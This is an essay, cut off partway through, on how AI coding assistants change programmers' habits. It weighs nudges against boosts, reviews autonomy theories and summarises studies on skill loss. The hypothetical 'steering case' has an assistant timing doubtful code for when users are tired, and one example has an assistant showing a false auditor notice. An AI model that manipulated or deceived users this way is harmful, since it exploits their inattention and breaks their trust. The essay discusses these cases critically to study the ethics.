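As an example of a boost, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe a course that taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in two drawers, and to move money between them only with a written IOU. At the end of the month, the business drawer showed the profit. This simple rule improved the owners' financial practices more than standard accounting lessons did. In another example, a computer tutorial taught people to turn probabilities into frequencies, such as "8 in every 1,000", which are easier to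 reason with. The participants had lost none of the skill 15 weeks later.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest a practical test. If people go back to their old behaviour when the intervention ends, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. In the idiom case, the programmer would keep writing the one-line form without the assistant. In the steering case, engineers could remove the influence by randomising the timing of suggestions, and she would presumably accept doubtful code less often. In the earned-trust case, she has learned about the assistant but gained no new programming skill that could persist without it.

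The fatigue case shows a weakness in the test. Suppose the company cuts the number of prompts to three a day, and the programmer still approves them unread out of habit. Her behaviour has persisted, but she hasn't become more competent at anything. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff recognise that a repeated nudge can produce a routine that outlasts the nudge, and they say the nudge has then become a boost. This seems too generous, because they define a boost as something that improves a competence, and a lasting change in behaviour is only evidence of such an improvement.

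They also argue that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, because a boost needs the person's active cooperation and so has to be open about its aim. When an assistant offers a hint and waits for the programmer to try, she can decline. A company that profits from steering people has a reason not to boost them, because people who judge well for themselves are harder to steer.

### An assistant has to suggest something

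Defenders of nudges often reply that this kind of influence can't be avoided. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a form has to have some default. As Thaler and Sunstein put it, "choice architecture is inevitable". An assistant can't avoid it either. If it completes a line of code, it must pick one continuation, and if it displays five candidate passages, one has to be at the top. Showing nothing also has an effect, since the programmer then falls back on habits from older tools, colleagues and textbooks.

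This defence does show that a programmer can't reasonably object to an assistant merely because it influenced her, since any assistant would have done so.

Even if some influence on users is unavoidable, a particular influence may not be. Suppose an assistant can complete a piece of code in two ways and has to offer one first. It could choose the version that matches the rest of the project, the one less prone to errors, or the one this user is most likely to accept unread at the end of the workday. Any of these rules would settle the order, but only the last relies on her inattention, and the company that makes the assistant could drop it and still offer suggestions. Similarly, a surgeon has to describe the odds of an operation somehow, but he doesn't have to pick the wording that gets the most patients to agree. He could give the chances of both success and failure.

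A defender might answer that every order exploits some weakness, because people tend to take whatever comes first. That is partly true, so the reason for putting an option first matters. If the assistant puts the safer version first because it is safer, it still benefits from the user's inertia, but she would probably accept the reason if she heard it. She would be less likely to accept that an option came first because she was tired. Because a company has to choose some order, it can be excused for influencing its users, but not for deliberately fitting that influence to their weaknesses.

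### Signs that a user has learned

These ideas suggest three practical signs that an assistant has taught a user a new way of working:

- she can say why the new way is better;
- she can apply it without the tool;
- she can reject it where it doesn't fit.

The test of whether a user can explain why she works the new way comes from Scheffler's emphasis on reasons, and the test of whether she can work without the tool comes from the idea of a boost. The ability to reject the new way separates learning from indoctrination and mindless habit, because an indoctrinated person won't question what she has absorbed and a person acting from mindless habit doesn't stop to think about what she is doing.

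None of the signs is perfect. Skilled people often can't explain what they do, much as native speakers follow grammatical rules they couldn't state. It may therefore be enough that the user recognises a good reason when she hears one. She might also repeat the assistant's explanation without understanding it. Rejecting the new way where it doesn't fit is better evidence, because she has to apply the reason to a situation nobody explained to her.

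The signs also describe only the result of an influence. A teacher who pretends there will be a surprise test to make his pupils revise may leave them with all three abilities, but he has still deceived them. To judge how an influence worked, we need something like Scheffler's condition or the accounts of manipulation.

### One idiom, learned twice

A small example in the programming language Python shows how the signs can come apart. Suppose a program has a list of employees' names and a list of the hours they worked, and has to print them side by side. Many beginners write a loop that counts through the positions in the list:

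```python
for i in range(len(names)):
    print(names[i], hours[i])
```

An assistant might suggest this instead:

```python
for name, worked in zip(names, hours):
    print(name, worked)
```

Python's built-in function `zip` takes one item from each list at a time and pairs them up. The new version has no counter to get wrong, and it is closer to how a person would describe the task in words. It also works with data that a program can't look up by position, such as lines read one by one from a file.

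The two versions behave differently when the second list is too short. If there are three names, Ada, Ben and Cleo, but only two entries for hours, the counting loop prints Ada's and Ben's hours and then stops with an error because it can't find a third entry. The version with `zip` prints the same two lines but finishes normally, because `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list, so the programmer gets no warning that Cleo was left out. Since Python 3.10, she can write `zip(names, hours, strict=True)`, which produces an error if the lengths differ.

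Ruth learns the idiom and understands it. When the assistant first suggests `zip`, she asks what happens if the lists don't match, tries it with three names and two entries, and sees that the third name, Cleo, is dropped. From then on she uses plain `zip` for lists that her own program builds together, such as pairs of coordinates. For payroll data, which comes from two different files, she adds the strict setting.

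Joan learns it by repetition. She accepts the suggestion sixty times, and it always works because her lists are always the same length. Soon she types it herself, even in an editor with no assistant. If a colleague asks why it is better, she says it's the modern way. Then one month the hours file is missing its last row, and because she uses plain `zip`, an employee doesn't get paid.

Both women accept the assistant's suggestion more often than they used to, and both would keep using `zip` if they lost the assistant. The influence on Joan is therefore probably a boost by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test. But she doesn't know the reason for using `zip`, so she can't see where the idiom fails.

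Nobody has manipulated Joan, though. The suggestion was good all sixty times, and the assistant did not rely on her being tired or distracted. She is roughly like Peters's children before they learn the reasons for their habits, and she may now read the documentation because of the missing payment. The assistant could have saved her the trouble by adding one sentence about lists of unequal length when it first suggested `zip`.

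### A trial with 52 developers

Researchers have begun to measure how often people end up like Ruth or like Joan. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups of 26. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Both groups could read the instructions and search the web. One group also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request.

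Afterwards everyone took a quiz without using AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered reading code, finding errors and the concepts behind Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says participants knew a quiz was coming but that the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Either way, the gap is large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation, and would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

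The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which is what the quiz tested.

The average also hides big differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

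| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
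| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it follow-up questions otherwise worked in almost the same way as those who delegated everything, but they scored more than twice as high.

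These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. People who ask good questions may already be better at learning new libraries, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would have helped the others. It still fits Scheffler's account well, because everyone had the same assistant and the people who learned most were generally those who asked it for reasons. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so accepting code more slowly is probably no substitute for thinking about it.

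The trial lasted about an hour, and the programmers took the quiz right after the tasks. The trial can't show whether the gap would last or whether the programmers would have learned Trio properly if their jobs had depended on it. It also tested a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which leave them less to do.

### Schools and later experiments

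*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern in a larger experiment, in which nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics. The experiment ran in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes and over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils had no AI, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutor version that the researchers had instructed to give hints but not the answer.

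During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor version got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one. (The match with Shen and Tamkin's figure is a coincidence, as theirs is a difference in percentage points.) According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the tutor version largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the test than pupils who had practised without AI.

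Users of the tutor version more than doubled their practice grades but learned no more than anyone else. Good work done with a tool is therefore weak evidence of what the person has learned, and so are a programmer's output and her acceptance rate.

Most later experiments with programmers have found similar results to Shen and Tamkin's, though with different designs. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half of them used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. When the students then had to extend their games without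 the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from better code. Since both groups had AI, the difference came from how much of the work the students had to do themselves.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found a smaller effect. They asked 35 people to write one short program alone and another with a chat assistant, then planted errors in both. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they wrote themselves, 80% in code they produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They evidently learned something about the code by working with an assistant, though less than by writing it themselves. Eight participants, mostly less experienced, said they had trouble with code they didn't expect, such as unfamiliar functions or compact shorthand. An idiom like `zip` that shortens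 code for an expert can therefore make it harder for a beginner to follow.

AI help may also affect how long people keep trying. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but did worse and gave up more often once they no longer had it. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers.

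Observational evidence is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people acquire elite skills, found that newer cohorts practise differently, in a way consistent with using AI, but its tests don't establish that AI caused the change. It relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for that causal link, so it doesn't count as independent support.

Some results are more favourable to AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which learning gains on mathematics problems were 17% with help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 programmers that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that an AI mentor barred from supplying answers could help disadvantaged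 pupils manage their own learning.

These findings are compatible with the others. AI seems to help people learn when it explains or gives hints and leaves the work to them, and to hinder their learning when it does the work for them. This conclusion is tentative because most of the studies were short and few varied only the assistant's design.

### Is it bad to lose a skill?

If heavy users of assistants do become worse at programming alone, it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged them. Most people who own a calculator have forgotten how to do long division, and few programmers can still write the machine instructions that their code turns into. They gave up these skills for good reasons and spent the time on something else. One student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment reasonably asked what the point was of learning all this when AI could build it for you.

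In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the assistant cut the average time for writing a program from almost 25 minutes to under 15, but participants took half a minute longer to search the code for errors and missed about one more error in every twelve. Many people would happily accept that trade for a small, unimportant program. Eleven participants said they were more comfortable handing over a task when it was simple, unimportant or easy to verify.

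Calculators, however, hardly ever make mistakes, whereas assistants make mistakes that somebody has to notice. Anthropic worries that programmers who learn with AI may not develop the skills they need to check what it writes. The less a programmer understands about code, the worse she is likely to be at estimating p, the chance that a suggestion is right, and so at telling when she shouldn't rely on the assistant. Forgetting long division doesn't make someone worse at judging when to rely on a calculator.

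This argument will weaken if assistants become so reliable that their errors hardly matter. It would remain strong where a single mistake has serious consequences or where a person is accountable for the result.

Beginners have a stronger complaint than experts. An expert who stops writing loops by hand knows what she is giving up and could probably relearn it. A beginner may never acquire the skill, and she can't easily judge its value without having it. If Liu is right about persistence, the beginner may also become less willing to do the hard work of catching up.

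It also matters whether people notice when they learn or understand less with AI, and the evidence on this is mixed. The Turkish pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. But the programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial reported learning less than the others did, and some said they had felt lazy. Balepur and colleagues' students also recognised that they understood their code less well with the agent, but they preferred the agent anyway.

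On balance, losing a skill is a disadvantage, but people can have good reasons to accept it. If someone gives up more than she gains by handing over her work, that alone doesn't mean anyone has wronged her, though whether she can hand it over and remain autonomous is a further question. We would object to a company hiding the loss of skill, or designing the assistant to withhold explanations so that users stay dependent on it, even if users had lost very little skill so far.

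### Tools that teach nothing

Many good tools don't teach their users anything, but that doesn't make them manipulative. A dishwasher doesn't make anyone better at washing up. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the machine without explaining how, and nobody calls it manipulative. It doesn't deceive the programmer, wear her down or take advantage of her inattention.

This limits teaching's use as a criterion. It gives a good reason to approve of the idiom case, provided the programmer learned as Ruth did. But in the earned-trust case she may have learned nothing about writing code, and there is still nothing wrong with her accepting more from an assistant that has become more reliable. She doesn't learn to write better code in the fatigue and steering cases either. If we objected to every influence that fails to teach, we would have to treat her well-founded trust the same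 way as the steering case.

Failing to teach is objectionable in itself when someone has promised to teach. A company that sells a school a chatbot as a tutor has told the school that pupils will learn from it. If the chatbot just does the pupils' exercises for them, the company has let the pupils down, even though nobody has manipulated them.

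## The autonomy criterion

A compiler teaches its user nothing without wronging her, but an assistant that offers her doubtful code when she is tired seems to wrong her, even if most of the code works. One explanation is that the assistant interferes with her autonomy, her ability to govern her beliefs, aims and actions by her own judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the ancient Greeks used the word for city-states that governed themselves and almost never for people. Immanuel Kant later used it to describe how, in his view, reason gives itself the moral law. Writers on ethics today usually mean only a person's ability to run her life by her own beliefs and desires.

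The argument for using autonomy as a criterion goes like this:

1. People have a claim to govern their own work by their own judgement.
2. Some influences change people's habits in ways that escape or impair that judgement.
3. Such influences are therefore wrong, unless something cancels or outweighs the wrong.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that bypassing someone's judgement infringes their claim to use it. The philosopher Sarah Buss denies this, though it looks obvious.

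### A claim to one's own judgement

An employer can tell a programmer what to build, which language to use and how to lay out her code. If the company's style guide bans the one-line form for building lists, the ban overrides her taste, but few people would say it violates her autonomy. She knows the rule, can argue against it and can still think it silly. Respecting her autonomy therefore can't require giving her the last word. More plausibly, it requires that other people not bypass her judgement to get the answer they want when she makes the decisions that remain hers.

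There are good reasons to accept a claim of this kind. The user usually knows more about her project than the company that makes the assistant, and her colleagues will ask her, not that company, why the code failed. John Stuart Mill argued more generally that people have so often been wrong about what is right or valuable that they should keep the freedom to change their minds. He was defending free speech, but later writers have extended his argument to people's plans for their lives, and it applies to working habits too. A user who can't tell how her habits are changing will have trouble revising them.

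The claim has limits, especially where mistakes can harm other people. A hospital can require two people to read every change to the program that calculates drug doses, even if the author is sure of her work.

### Influences that escape judgement

The experiments with biased autocomplete support the premise that some influences escape judgement, since writers' opinions moved although most of them never noticed the bias. The fatigue case illustrates how an influence can impair judgement, because constant prompts use up the attention the programmer would need to judge them.

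Too many influences fit this description. Programmers pick up ways of naming variables from their first team, much as children pick up an accent, and hardly any of them decide to. If every influence that bypassed judgement were wrong, it would be wrong for a team to pass on its naming habits in this way. Yet a programmer may still govern such a habit in some sense, for instance because she could examine it later and drop it. The premise therefore needs a standard for when a habit is a person's own even though she never chose it, and philosophers have proposed several.

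### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts who feel the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and wishes it would not move him to act. The other is glad to have it and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug freely and the unwilling one does not.

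Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on a similar idea in the 1970s. In his early version, a person is autonomous if she identifies with the desires that move her and nobody brought about that identification by manipulation, deception or the like. He called the absence of such interference procedural independence. He later dropped the identification requirement and described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them.

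The idiom and earned-trust cases easily meet this standard. The programmer likes the one-line form and is glad she does, and she would stand by checking the assistant less now that it has become more reliable. In the fatigue case, if she wishes she still read the prompts, she resembles the unwilling addict in a small way. But a colleague with the same habit might say she would rather be home by six, in which case the prompts have not reduced her autonomy.

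The steering case is awkward for a theory based on approval alone. The programmer may be delighted with her new speed because she thinks it reflects the quality of the code. If her approval were enough, the assistant's influence would be acceptable as long as she didn't find out about it. Dworkin's procedural independence avoids this result, as does a requirement that she know the relevant facts when she approves.

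### How a person came to have a habit

John Christman argued in 1991 that autonomy depends on how a desire developed. He asked whether the person resisted that process, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention, provided that nothing was interfering with her ability to reflect. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she thought about how she came to have it. Alienation here means rejecting the desire and experiencing it as a constraint, which is stronger than mild regret.

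This standard is less demanding than Dworkin's early one, because people have plenty of habits they have never thought of approving. Joan, who learned the Python function `zip` by accepting it sixty times, would probably not have minded hearing how she learned it, at least before the payroll error. The programmer in the steering case would mind, because if she saw a chart of her assistant's errors by time of day, she would want to stop accepting its suggestions so quickly, and she would have a good reason.

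Reactions to the fatigue case would vary, which makes Christman's standard hard to apply to a product. Users could have the same history with an assistant and feel differently about it. We can use the standard to judge whether each of them is autonomous with respect to a habit, but a designer needs to know in advance whether to send so many prompts. People can also feel alienated from habits that serve them well. A programmer who learned to test her code from a bullying manager may resent the habit for years. Christman could reply that the habit is useful but not fully hers. That seems right, but it means an influence can reduce someone's autonomy while doing her good.

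### Responding to reasons

Other philosophers, writing mainly about moral responsibility, hold that an autonomous person can recognise reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, ask whether the process behind a person's action would have led her to act differently given sufficient reason. We can apply this test to an assistant's user by asking whether she would accept fewer suggestions if they got worse.

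In the idiom case, the answer depends on how the programmer learned the idiom. Ruth understands why `zip` can drop a name, so she rejects the plain version for payroll data, while Joan doesn't know that reason and so doesn't respond to it. In the earned-trust case, the programmer would accept less of the assistant's work if errors returned, provided she still checks often enough to notice them. By November she may have stopped checking, and the trust she formed on excellent evidence in March would then persist even if errors returned.

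The tired programmer does badly by this standard because she approves the next prompt whether it is to run the tests or to delete a folder. The steering case is less simple because, as Massimo Renzo argues about manipulation in general, the influence exploits her ability to respond to reasons and leaves it in place. Her acceptances may follow the quality of the code fairly well over a whole week, but they don't at five o'clock. Her performance then seems more relevant than her weekly average, since that is when the assistant has learned to offer doubtful code.

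A theory of autonomy must not judge people by their taste. Someone who has thought about it and prefers long, ornate functions is wrong, but she is no less autonomous. A safer test is whether she responds to considerations she herself cares about, such as whether her program works.

| Standard | Idiom | Earned trust | Fatigue | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the desire | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not if she regrets the habit | Autonomous, unless approval must be informed and independent |
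| No alienation from its history | Autonomous | Autonomous | Varies from person to person | Not autonomous |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Autonomous if she learned as Ruth did | Autonomous while she would notice new errors | Not autonomous | Not autonomous when it matters |

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who works on making AI systems pursue what people actually want (AI alignment), has proposed a standard that relies less on the person's verdict about herself. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that human values can change, that some of these changes seem fine and others don't, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they happen. Developers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Legitimacy in her sense depends on how the change happens and doesn't require the new values to be better. She thinks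 it is confusing to ask whether a change of values is good, because the standards for judging it change along with the values.

Her examples are three people who don't care for jazz at first and end up loving it. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something his friend can hear. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a platform shows each user, starts supplying jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it.

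Ammann suggests that the cases differ in how far each person determined the process and remained able to slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped on any evening. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then weakened her ability to leave. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but the platform's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

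These examples concern values, but the idea of course correction also applies to working habits. In the idiom case, the programmer resembles Daniel, except that the assistant gave her the first hint. She rejected the new form, investigated it and could have gone back to her loops at any time. In the earned-trust case, she can tighten her checking whenever she likes. The tired programmer could change her settings or take a break, but she first has to notice what is happening, and the prompts make that less likely. In the steering case, the programmer's position is like Finley's, but she can see less of what is happening, and she can't redirect an influence she doesn't know about.

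Designers can support course correction more easily than approval. A company can't easily give its users the right attitude to their habits, but it can give them a record of how much they read before accepting suggestions, and a way to slow the suggestions down. The mismatch between programmers' logs and their survey answers suggests that noticing a habit is harder than correcting it.

Ammann calls the account a starting point that comes nowhere near covering the practical complications, and she wants to test it on parenting and education. Those are difficult tests, because a toddler learning to talk neither directs the process nor can halt it, yet the process is legitimate. Some acceptable changes can't be stopped halfway even in adults, just as a patient can't change his mind under anaesthetic. In such cases, what the person agreed to beforehand has to matter more.

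Ammann worries that legitimate change could be prevented, and she draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people adopt a simple measure of something they value, they focus on what it captures, so they are less likely to notice what it leaves out. For example, students who concentrate on their grades may lose sight of curiosity.

An assistant that selects suggestions by acceptance rate could similarly limit a user's autonomy by matching her present tastes too closely. In the idiom case, the programmer rejected the one-line form at first. Suppose the assistant followed a rule like Cursor's and showed only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. If it estimated a 10% chance that she would accept the one-line form, it would stop showing her that form, and she might never learn it. She could still accept or reject every suggestion she saw, but she would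 lose a chance to discover what she prefers.

### When an influence produces its own approval

An influence can also change the attitudes we would consult to judge it. Alfred Mele describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above nearly everything else, while Beth has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he hires a team to brainwash her into having Ann's values. Beth then reflects on her new life and embraces it wholeheartedly. She and Ann would give the same answers if asked whether they approve of their habits, but it is hard to believe that Beth's habits are her own in the way Ann's are.

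A milder version could happen to any regular user. After a year with an assistant, a programmer may come to think that reading every line is fussy. If asked, she would say she approves of checking code less thoroughly, but she may approve because she has spent a year doing it. Asking her to reconsider doesn't solve the problem, because that year has also affected how she reconsiders.

Dworkin would discount approval produced by manipulation. But to apply his rule, we have to know already which influences are manipulative, so it would be circular to use autonomy to identify them.

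Approval still has some value as evidence despite this objection. Good education also leaves people glad to have had it, and nobody takes their gladness as a sign that something went wrong. But approval is weak evidence by itself, and evidence that the influence can't produce should count for more. If the programmer believes her lighter checking does no harm, her bug reports can show that she is mistaken, even if she has come to approve of it. This helps less with matters of taste, since no bug report could show that she was wrong to start preferring short functions. In those cases we have to judge the process by asking whether she met real alternatives and could have returned to them. It may also matter whether she gave her approval before or after the change, which is a question about consent.

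### Does manipulation leave choice intact?

Buss raises a more radical objection in a 2005 paper, arguing that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive one another have relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, she argues that manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy, because manipulators normally rely on their targets to choose and so don't take away their choice. Second, she denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by manipulative means.

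Although the programmer in the steering case presses Tab herself every time, she does so to get working software, and the timing of the suggestions makes her worse at getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a similar reply, that false beliefs can leave a person's values and reasoning intact but still reduce her ability to achieve the goals she has chosen, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy.

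This reply is too broad. A misprint in a manual also gives the programmer a false belief and makes her less likely to achieve her ends, but the printer hasn't violated her autonomy. The reply works better if it also requires that the influence succeed because of how it affects her judgement. The steering case meets this condition because the assistant gains acceptances from her inattention, while the misprint's effect doesn't depend on how carefully she thinks.

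Buss has a stronger argument about romance. A man who waits a day to answer a woman's message so that he doesn't seem too keen is managing her impression of him, and she might not want him to do otherwise. Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that tactics an autonomous person would agree to aren't wrongful manipulation. Romance may also be a special case. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan observes that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, although it still sets important limits on them. A programmer's relationship with the maker of her tools is much less intimate, and not knowing when doubtful code will arrive does nothing to improve it.

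Greenspan also offers an explanation that doesn't center on autonomy. She suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Programmers use an assistant on the understanding that it will help them write software, and a company that knowingly let it exploit their tiredness would break that understanding. This explanation seems about as good as the one from autonomy. Buss may therefore be right that autonomy isn't the whole reason to object, but she hasn't shown that it isn't part of the reason.

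### Manipulation that helps someone keep a resolution

Manipulation sometimes seems to support autonomy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has helped her carry out her own decision, and most of us would hesitate to say that he did wrong on balance. Still, it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help, which suggests that his manipulation was wrong to some extent. This is difficult to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy.

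A defender of the autonomy account could say that Irving did nothing wrong, but a more plausible reply is that he reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening and increased it over the following years. On this view, the long-term gain justified what he did, though honesty would have been better because it would have avoided the short-term loss. This won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

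An assistant could do something similar. Suppose a programmer has resolved to read every change to her company's customer database. When she is about to approve one unread, the assistant displays a false notice that an auditor will review it in the morning. She reads the change and finds an error. The notice helped her keep her resolution, but it was a lie, and a plain reminder of the resolution might have worked just as well. Designers of assistants usually have honest alternatives like this, so they can seldom use Irving's excuse.

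### Handing over judgement

A person can also use her autonomy to give up some control. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. For a while he can't do what he wants, but the ropes serve an aim he set for himself.

Suppose a programmer notices that by mid-afternoon she approves every action her coding agent proposes. She concludes that a second model would catch more risky actions than she does, so she turns on the agent's auto mode, which has that model review them. She then approves fewer actions herself, but her judgement has more effect on what happens to her code, because she used it once, while alert, to decide whether to delegate the reviews, a question she could answer.

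Her decision is autonomous because she knows roughly what she is handing over, has some evidence that the assistant can do it, and would find out if it stopped doing it well. She can also take the work back or give it to someone else. She doesn't have to read every line, but she does have to have decided to delegate, and people often delegate work to assistants without deciding to. Someone accepts a short suggestion unread because it is obviously fine, then a longer one, and after six months she no longer reads code she would once have read twice.

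Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) use "delegated agency" for situations in which AI frames, ranks or narrows choices that people used to make explicitly, while people may keep the formal authority. Claude Code's users, on average, approve nearly every permission prompt. A user who does this has formal authority, but how she picks the few prompts she refuses determines whether her judgement governs what the agent does.

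Default settings raise the same problem. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, a user who read the announcement and left the setting alone chose to delegate her approvals, but a user who never noticed the change made no such choice, even if she would have chosen auto mode when asked. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone wronged her, but the company can't cite the unchanged setting as evidence of what she wants.

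To be able to take work back from an AI assistant, a programmer needs to keep her ability to judge code more than her ability to write it. Mill thought that a person could not use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up freedom itself. Forgetting how to write a loop doesn't take away a programmer's freedom. People give up skills permanently, and she can still switch to another assistant or hire a colleague. But she has to be able to tell whether the replacement is any good. This makes Shen and Tamkin's trial more worrying, since the programmers with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors.

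A decision to delegate can be autonomous and still be irresponsible. If a programmer knowingly decides not to read changes to a payroll system, the decision is fully her own, but an employee who doesn't get paid as a result still has a complaint against her.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to encourage reliance on itself that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is bad for her.

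This test gives sensible results in clear cases, and it doesn't require the assistant to teach every time. A shopkeeper who needs a script to rename 400 photographs can have the script, while a student who says she is preparing for an exam should get hints first. In less clear cases, the model has to guess what a stranger would think on reflection, often from a few lines of text. If that person has used the assistant for years, that use may have shaped what they would think.

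OpenAI has moved towards a fuller view of autonomy. In March 2026, its *our approach to the model spec* gave respect for human autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions. The company argued that it would be deciding moral questions for everyone if its models obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society. In October, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains, and following instructions doesn't always do that.

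The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes two ways a model can fail. One is to follow instructions only literally, or to aim at immediate approval. The other is to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond with the relevant information or more time to think. If she is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision.

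Anthropic and OpenAI both appeal to what a person would think on reflection. Anthropic uses it to separate acceptable from unacceptable reliance, so a wrong guess about this could lead Claude to withhold help that a user wanted or give help that leaves her worse off. OpenAI uses it mainly as a reason to raise a point with the user and then let her choose. OpenAI's approach protects better against wrong guesses and fits Ammann's emphasis on course correction, because it gives the user a chance to notice what she is doing.

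A reminder also gives the user more to read. A coding assistant that kept asking whether she was sure would recreate the fatigue case while trying to protect her agency. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a user could presumably ask for fewer reminders. Guidance on how often a model should interrupt needs worked examples, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

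OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Even a model that did might not change the steering case, because in many code editors separate software decides which suggestions to show and when, and instructions for the model's behavior don't govern that software.

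## The consent criterion and preferences that change

Consent makes the difference between an ordinary operation and a serious assault, and it might also determine when an assistant may change how people work. On this criterion, an influence on a user's habits is acceptable if she validly agreed to it and objectionable if she didn't. The criterion is attractive because the user decides for herself, so nobody else has to judge whether her new habits are better than her old ones.

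### What valid consent requires

Most theories of consent come from medicine. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, report that writers on medical ethics usually list four conditions besides the act of agreeing:

- disclosure: the patient receives the relevant information;
- understanding: she grasps what it means;
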